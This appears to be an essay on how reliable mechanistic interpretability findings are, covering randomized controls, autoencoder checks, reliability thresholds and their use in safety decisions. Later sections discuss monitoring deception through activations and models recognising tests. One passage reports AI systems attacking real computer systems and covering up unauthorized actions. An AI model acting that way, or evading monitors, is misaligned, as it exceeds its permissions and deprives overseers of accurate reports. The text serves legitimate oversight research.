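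Most features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens. A description such as "the word 'river'" can be accurate for such a feature and would hold up on new text. Heap and colleagues accept that a random network performs some simple computation, which an autoencoder might describe correctly. A good score on a random network may therefore be valid, but it makes the same score on a trained network poor evidence that the network learned anything.

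Retraining the autoencoder with new seeds can reveal some artefacts that splitting the prompts would miss, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a test on a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Testing against randomized networks

Méloux and colleagues propose to replace the usual comparison with guessing by a comparison with untrained networks.

1. Make B copies of the network with the same design but random weights.
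2. Apply the same method to the trained network and to every copy, and record a result for each, such as a probe's accuracy.
3. Count the copies that do at least as well as the trained network, and calculate

p = (1 + that number) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random weights would rarely give such a good result. The team ran this test on three kinds of information, with 20 randomized networks for each.

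| Information | Trained network | Layers that did significantly better than the randomized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Final layers |

Every layer of BERT had easily beaten chance on sentiment. Comparison with the randomized networks ruled out that whole set of apparent discoveries, but the result for parts of speech partly survived.

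With only twenty randomized networks, p can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048, even if none of them matches the trained one. That only just passes the usual 5% threshold. BERT has 12 layers, and a simple correction for testing all of them would require p to be below about 0.004, which takes at least 239 randomized networks. Without a correction, testing every layer repeats the mistake that the salmon was meant to illustrate. The sentiment result may also have missed significance because there was too little data, since the later layers did show a growing advantage.

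The conclusions a randomization test can support depend on what the researcher randomizes. In the experiment on places, the team kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings already contained some information about where places are, so the comparison isolates what the later layers add. Wu and colleagues' finding that a linear formula can predict a city's coordinates in 17 models could therefore partly reflect the embeddings. Shuffling the labels, another common control, is less demanding because it would show only that the words in a review are related to its sentiment, which is true even if the network has learned nothing.

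A random control can also replace part of the method instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders in which they restricted either the feature directions or the inputs that activate each feature to random starting values. These restricted versions did almost as well as ordinary ones.

| Measure | Restricted | Ordinary |
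|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's activity explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score for written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Not all the versions were fully random. In one, each direction could move away from its starting point as long as its cosine similarity to that starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. That allows a turn of about 37°, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction originally at right angles to it. Some of the good results may therefore reflect learning.

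Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data generated from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. Explained variance would be the same on new data from the same source, so its reliability would not reveal that most of the features were missing.

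### When several explanations fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues consider beating a randomized network a very weak test. They attribute the deeper problem to a lack of identifiability. A question is identifiable if enough of the possible observations would single out one answer. To make this precise for interpretability, they say a researcher must specify the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and how to measure an explanation's errors. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the smallest error.

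Circuit discovery often fails this condition because pathways can be redundant. A circuit with only pathway A may be as faithful as one with only pathway B.

Split halves reveal this ambiguity only if the method sometimes chooses A and sometimes B. Suppose a method removes edges one at a time, starting from the last layer, and keeps an edge only if removing it harms the output. If B is in a later layer than A, the method will remove B first, since A alone preserves the output, and will then have to keep A. This happens on every half of every prompt set, so the overlap is perfect. But a method that started from the first layer would keep B just as consistently. Reversing the search order would expose the problem.

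As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues prefer reporting uncertainty over all the explanations that fit and choosing questions that can distinguish between them. They present this as a framework for future work and don't yet provide a procedure for a large model. Their argument also doesn't apply equally to every finding. Replacing one head's activity on a given set of prompts has a well-defined effect, but ambiguity arises when a researcher concludes from that effect that the head is where the model carries out the task.

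### From one trained model to others

All measurements of one network also share the chance effects of its training. In generalizability theory, the model is another facet, and nearly every study includes only one model.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data. To claim that other models share a circuit, a researcher has to say which instances the claim covers and have a way to recognize the circuit in them. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the third head in one training run need not correspond to the third head in another. A researcher therefore can't correlate two models' head scores by index, as one would with scores from two halves of a prompt set.

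Trott proposes five respects in which components of different models can correspond.

| Correspondence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have heads that do this job |
| Developmental | The heads appear at the same stage of training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relational | They work with the same kinds of other heads |
| Configurational | Their weights or activity have the same geometry |

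To test this, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs with different seeds. At 16 points during training, Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token when the model processed English stories.

In all four model sizes, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves of the strongest head's attention over training correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size, and at 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their attention rose faster and reached a higher peak. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, the heads appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

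The heads behaved very similarly from one story to another, so a split by story would have given high agreement for any single model. Someone who studied one run could have reported the layer with great confidence, but that result might not have held in the next run.

The high correlations between curves are weaker evidence than they seem, because every curve starts low and rises during training, and any two curves with that shape will correlate strongly. The similar timing of the rise is better evidence. Trott also notes that the study measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the models' predictions.

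One of five objections Trott considers is that interpretability may only need to describe individual models. Trott agrees that generalization would then be irrelevant, but replies that researchers do look for universal circuits, and that the field would be far less manageable if they had to start over with every model. The objection is strongest when someone needs to know about one particular model in use, because the finding doesn't have to hold in other models, although researchers may need to check it again after any further training.

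A related objection is that automated methods will soon find the circuits in each new model, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how those circuits resemble one another. Also, if an automated method gives different circuits under different settings, as in Mahale's experiment, applying it to two models won't show whether the models differ or only the analyses do.

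Trott chose an easy case study, attention to the previous token in closely related models, as a minimum that any theory of generalization should be able to handle. Critics might say it is too easy, and success on it is little evidence about complicated circuits. But the failure to find a consistent layer even in this case is informative.

The fourth objection is that two heads with the same function are the same for every useful purpose. Trott accepts that function may be the only strictly necessary correspondence, but argues that other kinds of correspondence add information. For instance, if two models acquire the same ability at different stages, their size or training data may explain the difference.

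Most developers release only one training run of each model and no intermediate versions, so outsiders can't make these comparisons. Trott replies that this makes the question hard to study but no less important, and points to Pythia and OLMo 2 as model families that researchers can already use.

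## Thresholds for findings that inform safety decisions

### Where psychology's cut-offs came from

Psychologists commonly treat a reliability of 0.70 as acceptable, and authors often credit this rule to the 1978 edition of Jum Nunnally's textbook. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) found that the textbook actually gave different figures for different purposes.

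| Purpose | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Early stages of research | 0.70 |
| Basic research | 0.80 |
| Important decisions based on one person's score | At least 0.90, preferably 0.95 |

The results of basic research are mostly correlations and differences between group averages. Errors in individual scores largely cancel in an average and shrink correlations only moderately. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.40. But a college may admit or reject a student because of that student's score, and the error in a single score does not average out. Nunnally found it frightening to permit any measurement error in such cases.

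Lance and colleagues searched 11 journals from 2000 to 2004 and found 90 articles that cited Nunnally's textbook, 40 of them for the 0.70 rule. Only four of the 40 concerned early research or the development of a new scale. Another 26 applied the rule to ordinary basic or applied research, for which Nunnally recommended at least 0.80, and eight used scales that fell short of 0.70 despite citing the rule. Nunnally had raised his figure for early research from 0.50 or 0.60 in the 1967 edition to 0.70 in 1978.

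A second cut-off of 0.70 has an even weaker basis. Researchers who average employees' answers to describe a whole team often require an agreement index of 0.70, and some cite a 1984 paper that doesn't contain the figure. Lance and colleagues traced the cut-off to a telephone call and a 1988 book chapter that they could not find anyone citing.

Many authors also fail to measure reliability in their own data. Guilford Press' *Psychometrics Primer* cites a review of more than 13,000 studies in which 55% of authors didn't mention reliability and about 16% only repeated a value from another source, such as a test manual. Reusing a value from elsewhere would be just as unsafe for circuits, because their overlap between halves varied widely from model to model in the study of judging models.

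### One named neuron

A reliability of 0.80 gives a standard error of measurement of √(1 − 0.80) = 0.45 standard deviations. Suppose a developer ranks a model's neurons by their contribution to deceptive answers and wants to monitor the top 2%. One neuron scores 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which puts it in the top 1% of measured scores. If true scores and errors both follow a bell curve, there is about a one-in-three chance that the neuron's true score falls outside the top 2%.

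| Reliability | Standard error, in standard deviations | Gap needed to tell two neurons apart | Chance that this neuron is truly in the top 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.96 | 34% |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.52 | 53% |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 66% |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 84% |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 96% |

The third column gives the difference in scores, also in standard deviations, that would be significant at the usual 5% level.

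Importance scores usually have a few extreme values, so these percentages are too pessimistic for a component that scores as far above the rest as a Name Mover head. Even so, they show why Nunnally wanted reliability above 0.80 for decisions about individuals. A safety team makes that kind of decision when it monitors, removes or blames a single neuron.

*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015), an article in a nursing journal, calls it misguided to use a reliability above 0.80 or 0.90 as the criterion for whether a test suits individuals, and recommends looking at the standard error of measurement instead. Network researchers can compute this error for each component. As in the example of the eight backup heads, an effect can be clearly above zero even when reliability is low. A claim that one named neuron contributes to a behaviour therefore needs an interval estimate of that neuron's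 effect. A reliability threshold is more useful for claims that rank or select components.

### Five proposed thresholds

Researchers have proposed at least five thresholds for interpretability findings.

| Proposal | What it measures | Threshold | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Average Jaccard index between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples | Above 0.8 | "Tentative", pending wider discussion |
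| *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* | Correlation of heads' effects between two halves of a text collection | 0.6 for "reliable"; below 0.3 is "unresolvable" | None |
| van der Ben and colleagues (the Stability Check) | Intraclass correlation, and overlap of top-ranked features, when one condition changes | At least 0.5, with 0.75 counting as good; at least twice chance | Convention |
| Mechanistic Validity, a website | Width of a 95% interval for scores such as faithfulness; standard deviation across at least three seeds | At most 0.05; at most 0.02 | "Reasonable" |
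| Mahale | Share of defensible analyses that give the commonest claim | At least 1 minus the tolerated error | Two auditors should reach the same conclusion |

Most of these numbers are conventions. Van der Ben and colleagues take their labels for the intraclass correlation from a 2016 guideline in the *Journal of Chiropractic Medicine*, and add that lower values can be acceptable in some applications. *Mapping psychometric statistics to words* criticizes the general practice of translating such values into words like "adequate" and "good". Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M1 — Reliability* calls both of its limits reasonable without explaining why. Conventions can still be useful, but nobody has yet shown that findings above any of these thresholds lead to better safety decisions than findings below them.

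The numbers also can't be compared directly. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* applies its threshold of 0.6 to the uncorrected correlation between halves. The Spearman–Brown formula converts 0.6 to a reliability of 0.75 for the whole text collection, and 0.3 to 0.46. Those thresholds are for deciding whether a correlation between heads' effects and another measure is worth interpreting, which is a research question about many heads. The Stability Check's minimum of 0.5 is lower still. It may be enough for comparing averages over hundreds of features, but the table for the single neuron shows that it guarantees little about any one feature.

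A Jaccard index of 0.8 means that two circuits of equal size share 89% of their edges. Because bootstrap samples share prompts, a circuit that passes may still change more than 11% of its edges on fresh data. Méloux and colleagues propose reporting circuits that fail with caveats rather than discarding them. They also note that the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could fail because its unimportant edges vary, even if a stable core performs most of the computation.

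Mechanistic Validity recommends drawing 100 random subsamples, each with 80% of the prompts, and computing the interval from the spread of the results. If the draws are without replacement, an average will vary only half as much across these subsamples as it would across new prompt sets of the original size. An interval reported as 0.05 wide should then be about 0.10 wide. Three seeds are also very few for estimating a standard deviation. If the results follow a bell curve, an observed standard deviation of 0.02 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.13.

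### Which findings would pass

Few of the findings in earlier sections would pass, and the ones that do are often narrow.

| Threshold | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index above 0.8 under the bootstrap | GPT-2 small's circuit for subject–verb agreement, which has one edge | The other seven combinations of model and task (0.33 to 0.69) |
| Correlation of 0.6 between halves | Effects of heads in GPT-2 | Effects of heads in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M |
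| Intraclass correlation of 0.5 | Simulation, detection and purity scores when only the description's wording changes | All four scores when the texts change |
| Standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds | Pythia's average detection score over five draws of texts (0.007) | Pythia's average simulation score over the same draws (0.24) |
| Commonest claim in at least 80% of analyses | None | All six versions of Mahale's claim (41% to 73%) |

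Detection scores on Pythia pass one threshold and fail another across the same five draws, because the average over features is stable but the scores of individual features are not.

Some findings fail only because the researchers used too little data. The effects of heads in Pythia-160M correlate at 0.42 between halves of 64 documents, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that about 135 documents per half would raise the correlation to 0.6. More documents would not help when a circuit fails because researchers disagree about the settings.

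Almost no findings meet Nunnally's standard for individual decisions, which is a reliability of at least 0.9. Even GPT-2's head effects, the most reliable in that study, reach only 0.89 after correction for length. The 2024 study by Li, Jin and colleagues of readability measures required 0.9, and several of the measures failed.

### A rule for regulatory filings

Mahale's proposal is the only one of the five that starts from an official decision. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to file technical documentation covering "the general logic of the AI system" and the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role. These provisions don't mention circuits, and a provider might satisfy them without using circuits, but Mahale considers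 circuits an obvious source of the technical content. Mahale therefore proposes a procedure for deciding when a provider can file a claim based on a circuit.

1. List the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish fixed code that turns any circuit into a written claim. A language model should not do this, because its own variability would add to that of the circuits.
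3. Run the analyses and find the share that give the commonest claim.
4. File the claim only if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerated error.
5. Report the share, how often two analyses disagree, how many analyses produced no claim, and the results broken down by circuit size.

Mahale set α at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in advance, so the most common claim had to cover 95%, 90% or 80% of the analyses. For GPT-2 small, it covered only 41.1%. The rule is attractive partly because a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct.

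If 80% of analyses give the same claim, the minimum under the loosest version of the rule, two auditors would reach different conclusions 32% to 36% of the time. When a share p of analyses give the most common claim, two random analyses both give it with probability p² and agree on some other claim with probability at most (1 − p)². Elsewhere in the same study, Mahale treats disagreement above 20% as a sign of instability. Keeping disagreement below that level would require p to be at least 0.89. At p = 0.95, two auditors would disagree about 10% of the time.

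The result also depends heavily on which analyses count. Mahale computed the 41.1% only from the analyses that produced a claim. Including the rest, more than half of the total, would lower the share to 20%. A provider could raise the share by leaving unfavorable options off the list. Requiring a citation for every option prevents a provider from inventing options but not from omitting them, so someone other than the provider would need to check the list.

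### How interpretability enters safety decisions now

Developers already use interpretability in safety work, though seldom in the form of a filed circuit. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand a network's mechanisms completely and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

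Reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. In its system card (test report) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic describes the model as much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activations.

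Anthropic's team also investigates incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and what in the context drove its decision. Interpretability is also used in testing before release. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about another team's similar change of direction, cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. If a model can recognize a test, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

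Lindsey says that Anthropic runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Technical primer* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, similarly describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. So for now, interpretability mostly supplements other evidence. A moderately reliable finding can be useful if it prompts someone to look more closely, because a mistake wastes some time, but it would be a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

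The proposed thresholds do not suit incident investigations well. An incident may consist of one transcript, so there is no prompt set to split, and a claim about what happened in that transcript does not depend on a sample of prompts. Investigators can still check whether their explanation holds when they use other defensible settings or another feature dictionary, or when they reword parts of the transcript that should not matter. To claim that the same mechanism will cause similar incidents, they need a sample of other cases.

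### Vaguer claims and larger circuits

One objection to any threshold for agreement is that researchers can meet it by making weaker claims. For example, almost any two analyses will agree that a behaviour involves some attention heads.

In Mahale's study, even the vaguest version of the claim, a statement addressed to people affected by a decision, fell short of 80% agreement. The analyses produced two forms of it, and the more common one covered 72.9% of analyses. Making the circuits larger worked much better. All 2,692 analyses that selected 5,000 or 10,000 edges produced the same claim, so a provider who restricted the list to circuits of those sizes would pass at any tolerance. However, random circuits of those sizes produce equally uniform claims.

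The Jaccard threshold has the same weakness. Two random circuits that each contain 89% of a network's edges have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.8, and a circuit made of the entire network always scores 1. At the other extreme, GPT-2 small's agreement circuit passed the threshold with a single edge.

Researchers can block the simplest version of this strategy by comparing each result with random circuits of the same size, or by using a chance-corrected index such as Kuncheva's. They should also settle the claim's wording and the circuit's size before seeing the results. A claim that passes these checks may still be too vague to be useful, and researchers cannot detect that from any reliability coefficient. Nunnally and a co-author added a relevant warning to the 1994 edition of the textbook: "never switch to a less valid measure simply because it is more reliable".

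### Monitors judged by what they catch

A more serious objection is that safety teams may not need stable features. If a monitor catches harmful behaviour in cases its developers didn't use to build it, then whether another training run would have used different features hardly matters. This fits the direction of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically.

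The objection is largely right about the claim that a monitor works. Different sets of components can produce nearly the same output, as with the two steering vectors for sycophancy. Requiring a Jaccard index of 0.8 for a monitor's components could therefore lead a developer to reject a monitor that works.

The monitor's measured performance is still an estimate from a sample. If it catches 45 of 50 harmful cases, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%. Mechanistic Validity applies its limit on interval width to measures of detection as well as to faithfulness, and meeting that limit at a detection rate of 90% would take about 550 harmful cases. Developers may have far fewer real examples, and if they generate the rest from a few templates, those cases are not independent.

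A monitor can also perform well on average and still give unreliable individual alarms. Two monitors that each catch 90% of harmful cases can disagree on up to 20% of them. Mei and Ma found that rewording a request can change a classifier's decision. A safety team that acts on one alarm is relying on a single score, so it should check whether the alarm persists after changes that shouldn't affect it.

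A broader version of the objection is that practical success is enough evidence. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) reply in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that someone still has to define success and check that the benchmark represents the conditions in which people will use the method. If a benchmark missed important cases, researchers should retest the method on others. The AI Security Institute adds that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, so a technique that works on one model still needs to be tested on the next.

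A developer needs the parts identified in a model to be stable if it claims more than the ability to detect deception. To claim that the model has no other route to deception, or that removing certain features will prevent deception, the developer has to know what the parts do and whether the search missed any.

### Passing a checklist

Thresholds may also give false assurance. Lan and colleagues warn of "a false sense of rigor when a study passes a checklist". Their main example is two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a neural network performs operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. A later paper found that both accounts were partly right but that the methods used had made them impossible to compare. Higher reliability would not have resolved the conflict, because each account could have been perfectly repeatable with its own method.

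Lan and colleagues propose continuous review instead of a single verdict. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms on a shared platform, and turn the lessons into guidelines that stay open to revision. The system would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and if one of them later failed, it would warn everyone following the claim. This could help readers of a safety report that cites a circuit, who might otherwise never hear that the circuit had failed to replicate.

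Lan and colleagues have yet to recruit the active users the platform would depend on. They also leave open who would enforce the guidelines and how anyone could affordably verify findings about the largest models. A developer who has to decide this week whether to release a model can't wait for researchers to reach agreement, so some fixed rule for judging the available evidence seems unavoidable, even if researchers later revise it.

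Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines with a stated reason for each, and cite precedents such as the reporting standard for microarray experiments in biology. The reporting list that accompanies the Stability Check comes close to this. It requires only details of the method and one measure of stability, and a paper can satisfy it with a poor result. Without a pass mark, researchers have less reason to adjust the claim or the circuit to reach one, and readers can apply the standard their own decision requires.

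Decision-makers also have to understand what they are reading. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a system card or safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy) may no longer show that anyone understands the system, because developers work under time pressure and AI can now write documents that look coherent without any human understanding behind them.

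Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker sign a statement of what they understand and what they don't. Tests would support the statement by checking whether the decision-maker can explain, reason about, challenge and revise the safety argument, and make predictions from it. For a circuit finding, the decision-maker could be asked to predict how much the circuit would change with a new set of prompts. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and report that doing so improved the safety argument. They devised tests for the decision-maker but have not yet tried them on anyone.
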